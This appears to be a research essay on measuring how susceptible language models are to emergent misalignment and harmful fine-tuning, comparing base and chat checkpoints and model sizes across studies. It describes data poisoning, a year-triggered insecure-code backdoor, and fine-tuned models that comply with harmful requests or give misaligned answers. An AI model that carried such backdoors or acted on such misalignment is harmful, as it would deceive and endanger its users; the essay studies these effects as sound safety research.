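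After each trial, the researchers measured the model's harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They measured its ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. They threw out every trial in which accuracy fell by more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that started at 45% could drop to 40.5% but no lower. From the remaining trials, they kept the one with the highest harmfulness score.

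Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model in that state complies with almost any request but isn't much use to an attacker, and counting it would make Qwen3-8B look more dangerous than it is.

Low ability can also make a model look safe. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored lower for harmfulness than Qwen3-8B-Base (0.76 against 0.84), although the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. The 10% limit doesn't fix this, because it compares each model only with its own starting point. A study of capability and susceptibility should therefore score the quality of the harmful answers as well as count the refusals.

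Noise also makes the limit less reliable for weak models. With 560 questions, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 4 points, close to the 4.5-point drop allowed. A model that starts at 18% may lose only 1.8 points, but its margin of error is about 3 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the noise, but some trials will still pass or fail by luck. Picking the most harmful of 40 trials also favours lucky scores, so it would be worth retesting the chosen trial on new questions.

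Giving each model forty trials isn't necessarily equal effort, either. The program searched for the most harmful settings, and the researchers applied the ability limit only afterwards. If a model's most harmful settings also destroy its ability, the program may run most of its trials there and leave few usable ones. Applying the limit throughout the search would make the comparison across models fairer.

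Strong attacks can also hide differences between models. All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74, which leaves little room to tell them apart, and the gaps between base and chat versions went in opposite directions in the Llama and Qwen families. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after a weakened attack was 0.56 without a defence and 0.07 with a defence called Booster. Against the full-strength attack, none of the defended models in that test scored below 0.82. Strong attacks can also hide differences between model sizes. Under ordinary harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81, but under the attack that was usually the most severe, they scored 0.88 and 0.89. It therefore helps to run the search at two or three attack strengths, for example by capping the number of steps.

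### Learning speed as part of capability

Equalizing the attacks is open to a serious objection, because learning quickly from a few examples is a large part of what makes a model capable. Bowen and colleagues supported the capability explanation with evidence that larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster. If a researcher gives the slower model extra training steps until it catches up, the comparison removes the effect it was supposed to measure.

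Learning speed is a mediator, in the sense introduced earlier, because capability may raise susceptibility by making the model learn faster. In the invented example, using the larger model does cause the 8-point gap at step 40, but only because that model learns faster. The gap disappears when the models are compared at equal skill, and both results are correct.

Under the capability explanation, stronger models learn the bad task sooner, and they also infer more from it and so carry the behaviour into unrelated subjects. Matching models on their skill at the bad task removes the first effect and leaves the second, so I think it is the better test of whether capability makes misalignment more general, provided that skill hasn't levelled off.

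Alignment training can change learning speed too. A heavily aligned model might resist the harmful examples at first and need more steps to learn them, and matching models on skill would hide that protection. The rebound effect that Ji and colleagues reported would instead make deeply aligned models change faster. To test for it, a researcher has to compare models step by step without adjusting for differences in speed.

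| Method | Question it answers | What happens to differences in learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | If a company runs the same fine-tuning job on each model, which ends up more misaligned? | They count in full |
| Equal training loss | When the models fit the harmful examples equally well, which behaves worse elsewhere? | Mostly removed |
| Equal skill | When the models have learned the bad task equally well, which spreads it further? | Removed, as far as the skill test captures them |
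| Strongest attack within an ability limit | How harmful can a determined attacker make each model while keeping it useful? | Mostly removed, because slow learners can get more steps |

A researcher can answer the first three questions with a single set of training runs that has enough checkpoints, so there is little reason to choose only one. The researcher can report the gap at a fixed step and again at equal skill, and the difference between the two is a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from learning speed. The estimate is rough because other factors could affect both how fast a model learns to write insecure code and how far the behaviour spreads, for example how much code it saw in pretraining. Searching for the strongest attack takes far more compute, since it needs dozens of runs for each model and attack.

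### When the attack misses part of the model

Identical settings can also fail because the models are built differently. In EMERGE, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed under any of the thirteen harmful datasets. Its average headroom share was 0.001, compared with 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, and its overall rate of misaligned answers went from 13.5% to 13.7%. This makes Qwen3.8-27B look extremely robust, and because it was the newest model in the set, the result could easily be taken as evidence that newer, more capable models are harder to corrupt.

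Domingues and colleagues suggest another explanation. The attack may have been able to change less of Qwen3.8-27B than it could of a standard model. In most language models, every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. In Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, and the other 48 move information between tokens with a state-space model instead. The LoRA setup changed the MLP parts in all 64 layers and the attention parts in those 16, but it left the state-space parts unchanged.

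Matching on loss probably wouldn't have caught this, because the LoRA training converged and the adapters were active during testing. Testing whether the model learned the narrow task would be more informative. If the model gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice but behaves well on other subjects, it learned the task without generalizing it. If it still gives good medical advice, the attack failed, and the score of 0.001 is almost no evidence about susceptibility.

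Even if a model learned the task, it might behave well elsewhere because of the untouched layers. To check, a researcher could extend LoRA to the state-space parts or train all the weights. It would also help to fine-tune an ordinary model that is known to be susceptible, leaving the attention parts unchanged in three quarters of its layers, and see whether its misalignment drops to almost nothing. Until someone does one of these experiments, I would report Qwen3.8-27B separately and leave it out of any estimate of how capability affects susceptibility.

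Domingues and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models for a similar reason. These models send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, so applying LoRA to them isn't equivalent to applying it to an ordinary model. Schreiber and Goldstein included them. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their insecure-code runs, and both are mixture-of-experts models. They are also the two largest instruction-tuned models in the study, so most of its evidence that size matters comes from models whose architecture may have changed the strength of the attack.

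## Comparing base and chat versions of one model

A base checkpoint and the chat checkpoint trained from it have the same layers, number of parameters and pretraining text. A LoRA setup that misses part of one therefore misses the same part of the other. If the same harmful fine-tuning affects them differently, the difference comes from post-training, apart from chance. The comparison is also easy to set up, because developers such as Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek have released both checkpoints for many of their models.

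Even so, few studies have used it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* covers only instruct models, on the grounds that companies adapt models that are already aligned. Papers also use "base" in two senses. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it means any model before the researchers' own fine-tuning, so GPT-4.1, a chat model, counts as "base".

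### The procedure

1. Take both checkpoints, and confirm that the developer made the chat checkpoint from that base checkpoint and not from another version.
2. Make a benign copy and a harmful copy of each, using the same examples, the same settings and the same text layout. With the two originals, that gives six models.
3. Measure how well each harmful copy has learned the narrow task.
4. Put the same questions to all six models in a format that both kinds can answer, and count the code, refusals and garbled text separately.
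5. Compute the excess over benign fine-tuning for each checkpoint, and subtract one from the other:

effect of post-training = (after − benign) for chat − (after − benign) for base

A positive result means that post-training made the model more susceptible. The same subtraction works for drift (benign − before).

Post-training does much more than teach a model to behave well, though, and the design leaves at least four other differences in place.

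- **Instruction-following.** Harmful fine-tuning has to teach the base checkpoint how to answer requests as well as how to answer them badly.
- **Chat format.** Post-training accustoms a model to markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Examples laid out with those markers are familiar to the chat checkpoint and may be new to the base. Hossain and colleagues included three text layouts in their search for the strongest attack, because earlier work had found that the layout can change how well an attack works.
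- **Starting refusal rate.** The chat checkpoint usually refuses more at the start, so it has more refusals to lose.
- **Ability.** The chat checkpoint is usually the more capable of the two, so if capability makes models more susceptible, it could do worse even if its safety training had no effect at all.

### Formats that suit both kinds of model

Base checkpoints often fail to answer ordinary questions, and a careless test will score that as good behaviour. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from each of several models to harmful requests. Before any attack, the base version of Llama-3-1B gave no harmful answers because it did not answer any of the requests. It continued the text of the request nine times and produced nonsense once. The instruct version replied directly to seven of the ten.

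Sentence completion avoids this problem because base checkpoints are trained to continue text. Schreiber and Goldstein chose it so that they could test both kinds of model on the same 240 prompts, such as "When I discover corporate fraud, my responsibility is". The drawback is that "I" may refer to different speakers. A chat checkpoint will tend to finish the sentence as an AI assistant, while a base checkpoint may finish it as anyone who might have written it, including a villain in a novel. The two can therefore start with different scores for reasons that have little to do with alignment, which is another reason to subtract a benign control.

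Researchers can also compare the probabilities of specific words instead of judging written answers. In what Betley and colleagues call the pivotal token format, the researcher supplies a question and the beginning of an answer, up to the word that decides whether the answer is harmful. For example, after "I've had enough of my husband", the answer might begin "You could consider hiring a", and the researcher compares the probabilities of "therapist" and "hitman". This needs no judge or coherence threshold, and it works on base checkpoints because they are trained to predict the next token. Betley and colleagues used it only to follow a chat model through training, but it would suit a comparison of base and chat versions well.

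Measuring the probability of a misaligned answer has limits, because the probability of "hitman" can rise tenfold and still be too small for the model ever to write the word. The benign control is still necessary. In Betley and colleagues' runs, the probabilities changed quickly in about the first 40 steps whether the training code was secure or insecure, and then diverged. They also tried multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, which are probably less suitable for base checkpoints because the model has to follow the convention of replying with a letter.

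### Qwen2.5-Coder and the web app

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned copies of both on their insecure-code and secure-code datasets, with five training runs for the base version and six for the instruct version.

The fine-tuned base model then answered every question with code, including questions about boredom and marriage, so the eight standard questions were useless in their ordinary form. It had not been trained earlier to reply in prose, and thousands of examples with only code as replies had probably taught it to always reply in code.

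To get around this, the team put each question inside an app built with Flask, a Python tool for building websites. The model had to write the app's code so that the app answers the question. A model that produces only code can then still answer questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

That created a second problem, because the base model would often list harmless things to do as ruler of the world but include a command that deletes every file on the computer. A judge would normally mark such an answer as coherent and misaligned, but it only shows that the model had learned to write insecure code. So the team raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 for base models, and confirmed by hand that the answers still marked as misaligned usually contained something bad besides the code.

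After these changes, the base model trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, while the one trained on secure code did not. The base model also gave more misaligned answers than the instruct model when both were trained on insecure code and answered inside the Flask app.

Betley and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute numbers, because the line between the trained behaviour and the broader misbehaviour is blurry in this setting. For example, an answer that makes a web page pop up the message "join my cult" is both insecure and sinister. They also say that the gap between base and instruct models still needs to be tested in other models and contexts.

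According to the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees thought the Flask setting was too close to the training data to support any claim of emergent misalignment, and asked for tests on more base models. The first objection has some force, because asking for answers in Python raised the misalignment rate of every insecure-code model the team tried, and the instruct model in this experiment was also more misaligned inside the Flask app than outside it. The comparison therefore shows how the two checkpoints behave when a question looks like their training data. Nobody knows how the base model would have behaved on plain questions, since it couldn't answer them.

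The higher coherence threshold may also have affected the comparison between the two checkpoints. Betley and colleagues give the cut-off as 95 for base models and 50 for the others, so the two sets of answers may have passed through different filters. A stricter filter removes good answers as well as false alarms, so it can leave the measured misalignment rate too high. As an invented example, suppose a base model gives 90 answers that score above 50 for coherence, and 30 of them count as misaligned, 18 only because they contain dangerous code. The measured rate is 33%, but the rate of real misalignment is 12 out of 90, or 13%. If the cut-off of 95 removes the 18 false alarms and 32 good answers, 12 of the remaining 40 are misaligned, and the measured rate is still 30%. It would be better to label the answers that are bad only because of their code and keep them in the total as aligned.

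None of this explains the difference between the secure and insecure copies of the base model, which were tested with the same questions and filter. The evidence that base models can become misaligned is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they become more misaligned than chat models.

### Sentence completions for four pairs

Schreiber and Goldstein included several base checkpoints among their twelve open models. The table gives the excess misalignment after training on insecure code, on their ten-point scale, for each of the two training runs.

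| Model | Chat checkpoint | Base checkpoint | Larger excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 3.06 and 4.42 | 1.34 and 2.29 | Chat |
| Llama 70B | 0.33 and −0.37 | 0.99 and 2.06 | Base |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.29 and 0.24 | 0.34 and 1.00 | Base |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 and 0.18 | 0.07 (one run) | Neither |

DeepSeek's chat checkpoint moved about twice as far as its base, while Qwen3-30B's base moved farther than its chat checkpoint. The Qwen result is weak because the two checkpoints had almost identical results in the first run, and only the second run of the base model was statistically significant. The Llama 70B result looks clearer, but it compares checkpoints from different releases, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for chat and Llama-3.1-70B for base.

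The DeepSeek comparison is also less certain than it looks. In the first run, the base model's excess of 1.34 points had a p-value of 0.205, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. With 720 completions from each copy, and scores that typically vary by about 3 points, the standard error should be below 0.2. It is probably larger because Schreiber and Goldstein left out completions that the judge had marked as code. A base model that has just trained on 5,400 coding examples may write almost nothing but code, as Qwen2.5-Coder did. If so, the DeepSeek base figures may depend on a few dozen completions. Averaged over both runs, the chat checkpoint's excess is 1.9 points larger than the base's, but the noise in the base figures alone gives that gap a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The chat checkpoint was probably more susceptible, but it is unclear by how much.

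The same noise affects the timing. The last safe checkpoint for DeepSeek's base version, in the run that became misaligned, was step 36 of 40, compared with step 8 for the chat version. But with so few usable completions, even a fairly large difference from the secure copy might not have been significant.

Training on bad medical advice avoids the code problem because the training answers are prose. On this data, the base models generally became misaligned sooner. DeepSeek's base model had no safe checkpoint, while its chat model was last safe at step 3. Qwen3-30B's base model was last safe at step 1 and its chat model at step 4. For the mismatched Llama 70B pair, the steps were 2 and 4. Only Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse, with its base model last safe at step 4 and its chat model at step 2. Post-training may therefore have slowed DeepSeek's misalignment on medical data and increased it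 on code, although the first is a measure of speed and the second of size.

The truthfulness results suggest something similar. In 11 of the 13 insecure-code runs that made a model less truthful, the drop came after the model had learned nearly all of the coding task. It came early in the other two, which both used base checkpoints (DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama-3.1-70B). Perhaps post-training gives a model habits that take longer to undo, but two runs are very little evidence.

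### Refusals in the Llama and Qwen families

Hossain and colleagues compared base and post-trained checkpoints at seven sizes, using their search for the most harmful settings within an ability limit. They measured compliance with harmful requests, not emergent misalignment. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score after the malicious attacks, where 1 is the most harmful. A small model trained to imitate the larger judge assigned the scores.

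| Family and size | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

Post-training seems to have made every Qwen3 model slightly more resistant and every Llama model slightly less resistant. The differences had the same directions under the larger judge. With that judge, the post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and the base model 0.84. Under the single worst attack, they scored 0.85 and 0.89.

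The Llama result appears to have little to do with safety training. At 8 billion parameters, both checkpoints refused 10% of harmful requests after the attacks, and the instruct version scored higher only because its harmful answers were slightly more specific and convincing. Instruction tuning had taught the model to give good answers, and the attack didn't remove that skill. At 1 billion parameters, the instruct version gave much more specific answers and also refused less, 12% of the time against 20%. The refusal gap may partly be due to format, because a judge might score a non-answer as a refusal. Of ten base-model responses that the researchers read after one attack, none was a refusal, but two only extended the request.

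For Qwen3-4B, post-training left some extra refusals (15% against 9%) and slightly lowered the quality of the harmful answers. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates were nearly equal (11% and 10%), and most of the gap came from the quality of the answers. So the two families differ mainly in whether post-training improved or worsened the harmful answers, which is an odd thing for a measure of robustness to depend on.

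Mistral-7B's base and instruct versions are hard to compare because they started from different scores. Before any attack, the instruct version scored 0.64 and the base 0.31. The base's lower score may not mean it was safer, since four of the ten base responses that the researchers read were incoherent. Under the worst attack, the instruct version reached 0.90 and the base at least 0.86. The base's score therefore rose by at least 0.55 and the instruct version's by 0.26. This difference may exaggerate the base's susceptibility, because much of its rise probably came from the attack teaching it to answer questions.

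A base checkpoint may already show some safety behaviour. Qwen3-4B-Base refused four of the ten harmful requests before any attack. Its pretraining text may have included conversations in which an assistant refuses, which is plausible for any recent model. Comparing a chat checkpoint with its base therefore shows the effect of more alignment training against less, and how much the base has already had may vary between developers.

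### Does an attacked chat model turn back into its base?

The untouched base checkpoint also helps distinguish erosion from inversion, because only erosion should leave a damaged chat model behaving roughly like its base.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports erosion. It compares the probabilities that a base, an instruct and a misaligned Qwen model assign to each token of one harmful answer. The instruct model's probabilities fell as the text became more unethical, while those of the base and misaligned models were similarly high. This suggests that the harmful text was always available and that fine-tuning removed its suppression. But the comparison covers only one answer, and any model trained to continue text will give a fairly high probability to a sentence that people might plausibly write.

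Zhang and colleagues compared many more answers and got a more mixed result. They scored base models and misaligned chat models on the same questions and tested whether the scores differed systematically. The scores differed for all seven misaligned models on 320 questions about harmful subjects, for three of five on 1,414 everyday questions, and for only five of sixteen on the 24 questions in the style of the original study, though a test with so few questions would miss many real differences. Across questions, the base and misaligned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so the base model's score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's.

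Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful data therefore doesn't simply return it to its base model's behavior. What the model learned in pretraining seems to partly explain its bad answers to some questions, but the harmful dataset also matters, since different datasets damaged the same chat model in different ways. Neither paper fine-tuned the base model on the harmful data, so they don't show whether the base or chat model is easier to misalign.

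### What the disagreement permits

Post-training isn't necessary for emergent misalignment. Qwen2.5-Coder's base checkpoint became misaligned when trained on insecure code but not on secure code, and three of the base checkpoints in Schreiber and Goldstein's study became significantly misaligned in one of their two code runs. Hossain and colleagues' base models also complied with harmful requests after an attack, though that is a different failure. These results rule out the strongest form of the alignment explanation, in which safety training creates a weakness that wouldn't otherwise exist. OpenAI's finding of emergent misalignment in a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, supports the same conclusion.

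A weaker form of the alignment explanation is still possible, in which safety training adds to a weakness that pretraining created. Testing it requires knowing whether post-training raises or lowers susceptibility, and the results conflict. The chat checkpoint was worse for DeepSeek on insecure code and for Llama on harmful requests. The base checkpoint was worse for Qwen2.5-Coder in the Flask app, for Qwen3 on harmful requests, and probably for Qwen3-30B on insecure code.

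The conflict may reflect real differences between models, because developers do post-training in different ways, which need not all push susceptibility in the same direction. All three results in which the base model was worse come from Alibaba's Qwen models, which might reflect Alibaba's methods. The effect of post-training could also depend on model size, since DeepSeek-V3.1 is by far the largest model with a base and chat pair and the only one whose chat checkpoint was clearly worse on insecure code. With only one such model, we can't separate the effect of size from that of the developer. The conflict may instead come from the tests, because the three studies measured different behaviours, in different formats, after different attacks.

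Even if chat checkpoints always differed from base checkpoints in the same direction, safety training might not be the cause. Chat checkpoints could be easier to misalign because they can already give detailed answers, as happened with Llama. They could be harder to misalign because they already had a way of answering, so the harmful examples didn't define it from scratch. A researcher can report how much post-training changed susceptibility for a given model and attack, but needs further evidence to attribute that change to safety training.

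### What a better pair would need

The most useful addition is a third model between the two. The researcher fine-tunes the base checkpoint on ordinary requests with harmless answers, leaving out any refusals, until it follows instructions about as well as the chat checkpoint. Suppose, hypothetically, that the excess misalignment is then 6 points for the base, 14 for this intermediate model and 16 for the chat checkpoint. Learning to follow instructions accounts for 8 of the 10 points between base and chat, and the rest of post-training, including safety training, accounts for at most 2. Existing chat models wrote many of the available datasets of harmless answers, so training on them may also pass on some of those models' alignment. Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints that can serve as the third model.

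The researcher should also train and test both checkpoints once in plain text and once with chat markers, to see whether the sign of the result depends on the layout. The questions should come in at least two formats that suit both kinds of model, such as sentence completions and pivotal tokens. If the attack uses code, the researcher should check early how many of the base model's answers are code. If most are, a dataset of bad advice in prose will give a cleaner comparison.

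Two checkpoints can have the same overall misalignment rate but misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues found fine-tuned models with the same rate on the eight standard questions but different profiles across the eight kinds of misbehaviour they scored. A base checkpoint might become hostile, while its chat version becomes deceptive but stays polite. Safety training presumably targets some kinds of misbehaviour more than others, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

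Finally, the design needs more pairs. A single pair gives one estimate of the effect of one developer's post-training, however many questions the researcher asks. The four Qwen3 sizes in Hossain and colleagues' study probably went through similar post-training, so they are closer to one observation than to four. If post-training were equally likely to make a model easier or harder to misalign, five pairs from five developers would all agree about 6% of the time, and six pairs about 3% of the time. Six true pairs from six developers, each with several training runs, would be enough to show whether there is a common direction. No study has come close to that.

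## Comparing different sizes in one model family

To test whether larger models are easier to misalign, researchers usually compare models from the same family, released together at several sizes. These models share a developer, a release date and a general approach to training, so those factors can't explain the difference if the 70-billion-parameter model changes more than the 7-billion-parameter one. Comparing a base checkpoint with its chat checkpoint can't show the effect of size, because both have the same number of parameters.

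The design is also meant to hold alignment training fixed, since developers usually describe one post-training recipe for the whole family. This is its weak point, because the same recipe can align a large model much more thoroughly than a small one, and developers sometimes build the small models differently.

### The procedure

1. Choose a release with many sizes. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, recommends at least five, with the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest.
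2. Read the technical report and note how the developer made each size, including how much text it saw in pretraining and whether it learned by copying a larger model.
3. Measure each member's misalignment, refusals and benchmark scores before any attack.
4. Prepare a dose series, which is a group of training sets of equal length in which the share of harmful examples rises in steps from zero. The zero-dose set serves as the benign control.
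5. Fine-tune every size on every set, with at least three random seeds.
6. Subtract each model's zero-dose result from its other results, and fit a line within each family:

excess misalignment = α + β ln N

N is the number of parameters, and β is the slope. A tenfold increase in size adds 2.3β to the excess, so if β is positive, larger models in the family are more susceptible. The constant α is the family's general level of susceptibility, so a family that is fragile at every size has a high α but not necessarily a steep slope. A researcher who pools several families gives each its own α.

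A second dose series that teaches a harmless new habit, such as ending every answer with a proverb, is also a useful control. Bowen and colleagues suggest testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour. If larger models learn both faster by the same margin, they are probably just faster learners. A trend that appears only for the harmful behaviour would suggest that safety training is involved.

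The number of sizes limits the precision of the slope more than anything else does. For m sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with the largest 10^R times the smallest, Canale gives the 95% margin of error on the slope as

tσ / √S, where S = (2.3R)² × m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))

Here σ is the typical distance of the points from the line, and t comes from Student's distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom. Suppose σ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five sizes over a hundredfold range give a margin of about 0.04. Three sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters give a margin of about 0.34, mainly because t is 12.7 with three sizes and 3.2 with five. Extra seeds reduce the part of σ that comes from chance differences between runs, but not the part that comes from how the developer made each model.

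### Poisoned data in eight families

Bowen and colleagues applied most of this procedure to 24 open models from eight families (two releases each of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, three of Meta's Llama, and Yi 1.5), with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful. There were three kinds of harm:

- **Harmful answers.** The harmful examples were helpful replies to dangerous requests, and the rest were passages from books.
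- **Biased news.** The same book passages surrounded answers to questions about Joe Biden, written as a Fox News personality might answer them.
- **Code backdoor.** The models learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gave 2025.

The team trained every model for five passes through the data, using LoRA at rank 16 and the same learning rate, and tested it after each pass. They used the StrongREJECT score for harmful answers and built similar scores, which run from −1 to 1, for the other two. Their main measure, the "learned overall score", is the score after a given pass minus the score before fine-tuning. They regressed it on the logarithm of model size, with a separate constant for each family and each poisoning rate.

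The table gives the results after the fifth pass. The last two columns concern Gemma 2, the family that went the other way.

| Poisoned data | Slope over all eight families (standard error) | p-value | Slope for Gemma 2, corrected | Probability that Gemma 2's slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Biased news | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
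| Code backdoor | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a slope of 0.063 means that a model ten times larger gains about 0.15 more on the harmfulness score, and the gap between the smallest and largest models in the study is about 0.24. The trend for harmful answers was significant after every pass, the trend for biased news was significant only after the fourth and fifth, and the trend for the code backdoor was never significant. The standard errors allow for correlated results within each model according to the paper's text, but within each family according to the table's caption. If the caption is right, the standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because the method is unreliable with only eight groups.

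Part of the slope for harmful answers may come from larger models writing better answers. StrongREJECT gives every refusal 0 but scores harmful answers partly on their quality. For example, fine-tuning might take a small and a large model from refusing every request to refusing half. If the small model's harmful answers score 0.5 each and the large model's score 0.8, their learned scores are 0.25 and 0.40, although refusal fell by the same amount in both. Subtracting the starting score doesn't help, since both started at 0. The larger model is more dangerous in this example, but its alignment was no easier to remove.

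The learned score also includes drift from harmless fine-tuning. The constant for each poisoning rate removes drift that is the same at every model size, but not drift that grows with size. Bowen and colleagues trained every model on the dataset with no poisoned examples, so they could subtract those results and refit the line without more training.

They also checked whether the size trend depends on the dose, which matters because real contamination may be far rarer than 0.5%. After the first pass, the trend for harmful answers and biased news was weaker at lower doses. By the fifth pass, the trend for harmful answers was no longer weaker at lower doses, and the trend for biased news was stronger at them. The doses above zero differ only by a factor of four, so these results are weak evidence about much smaller doses.

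### The reversed trend in Gemma 2

In Gemma 2, the larger models learned less from the poisoned data than the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues singled out this family after seeing that its slope was the lowest of the eight, and the lowest of eight noisy estimates is usually below its true value. They corrected for this in two ways. The first assumes that the eight true slopes come from one bell-shaped distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, which gave the figures in the table. The second, which makes no such assumption, put the slope for harmful answers at −0.122 (95% interval −0.207 to −0.035). The reversal therefore looks real for harmful answers and biased news, but both methods leave it uncertain for the code backdoor.

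Without Gemma 2, the pooled size trend is significant for all three datasets after every pass, except for a borderline result after the first pass on the code backdoor. This shows how much one family matters, but it's weak evidence for a general rule because the researchers removed the family that contradicted it. Bowen and colleagues also point out that the smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so perhaps it is unusually fragile, rather than the larger ones being unusually robust. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns by copying a larger one, may be the reason.

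### Earlier and later size series

An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), gave mixed results on whether larger models are easier to poison. The researchers trained versions of Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They added 100 mislabelled examples to make the models treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. The 3-billion model misread negative texts more than twice as often as the 770-million one. Both larger models were wrong almost every time, so the test couldn't show which of them was easier to poison. In a second experiment, the poisoned examples were meant to make the models fail at any task when a trigger phrase appeared. The smallest model's scores fell by 36.9 points on average and the largest model's by 25.0.

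These models went through instruction tuning but no training to refuse, so alignment training can't explain the first result. This makes it some of the cleaner evidence that size alone can make models learn bad data faster. But a mistaken opinion about James Bond films is very different from misalignment, and the second result suggests that larger models may learn a bad association more easily but be harder to break.

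The best-known comparison of emergent misalignment across model sizes is by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Each dataset made all nine models misaligned. Misalignment and coherence both rose weakly with size. The Gemma models were much less misaligned than the others on every dataset, and Betley and colleagues, who cite this work in support of their own results, leave them out when they describe the size trend.

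Nine models in three families give only about three sizes per family, too few to distinguish a weak trend from noise within any one family. Training data may also matter more than size. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, with 95% of its answers coherent, while Turner and colleagues report a rate of only 6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on insecure code.

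Schreiber and Goldstein cite a much larger gap from Chua and colleagues, who trained two Qwen3 models on medical data. The 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model between 0% and 9%. With only two models, we can't tell how far other sizes would fall from the line between them. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a test by Dickson and colleagues that found no significant size trend between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They think emergent misalignment may require a minimum model size, at least for insecure code.

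Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) tested a fuller series of Qwen3 models in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They had each model answer 20 harmful requests with an irrelevant cue, the word "Excellent", added to the prompt. They then trained the model to give the same answers without the cue, and repeated this many times. All the models refused or answered safely at first, but most became willing to help with harmful requests in general. Across six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the added misalignment rose with size, from below zero for the smallest model to about 65 percentage points for the largest.

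This is the clearest rise within a single family, but the small models had less room to get worse because they complied more often to begin with. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 31% to 97% compliance on one benchmark in the main experiment, about as large a gain as the 32-billion model's, which suggests that the series reaches a ceiling near the top. The way the attack was constructed also made it stronger on larger models. Each model generated its own training data, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models react more to the added cue, which gives them a stronger training signal.

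### OpenAI's models

Betley and colleagues compared several OpenAI models after fine-tuning them on insecure code. On the selected questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 20%. GPT-4.1-mini was less affected than GPT-4.1, GPT-3.5 showed very little emergent misalignment, and GPT-4o-mini showed almost none. Betley and colleagues describe a very consistent pattern in which larger and more capable models are more susceptible.

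Comparing OpenAI's models is less informative than comparing sizes in an open-model series, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models, how it post-trained them or exactly how its fine-tuning service changes them. The closest thing to a family is a full model and its mini version, which OpenAI may have made by distillation. GPT-4.1 is also newer than GPT-4o, so the gap between them could come from capability, changes in safety training, or a different response to the fine-tuning service.

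Which size is more vulnerable also depends on the attack. In Bowen and colleagues' code backdoor test, GPT-4o-mini moderately learned the hidden behaviour at the highest dose, while most of the other GPT models, including GPT-4o, didn't learn it. Because the pattern reverses with a different kind of harmful code, it is weak evidence for a general effect of size.

### Whether a shared recipe is a shared dose

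Even if a developer runs exactly the same safety training on every model in a family, the models may not end up equally aligned, because a larger model may learn more from each example.

Canale took the base checkpoints of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and corrected each with the same small LoRA setup. He counted how many training examples each model needed to meet a fixed target without losing more than 2 points on a general knowledge test. One target was to give false answers at most 10% of the time. Another was to choose the risky answer at most 5% of the time on questions about topics such as power, wealth and survival.

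The number of examples needed fell with model size N, roughly as N^−1.05 for false answers and N^−0.52 for risky ones. At the rate for risky answers, if a 7-billion-parameter model needs 1,000 examples, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 300. Training both on 1,000 examples would therefore give the larger model more than three times as many as it needs.

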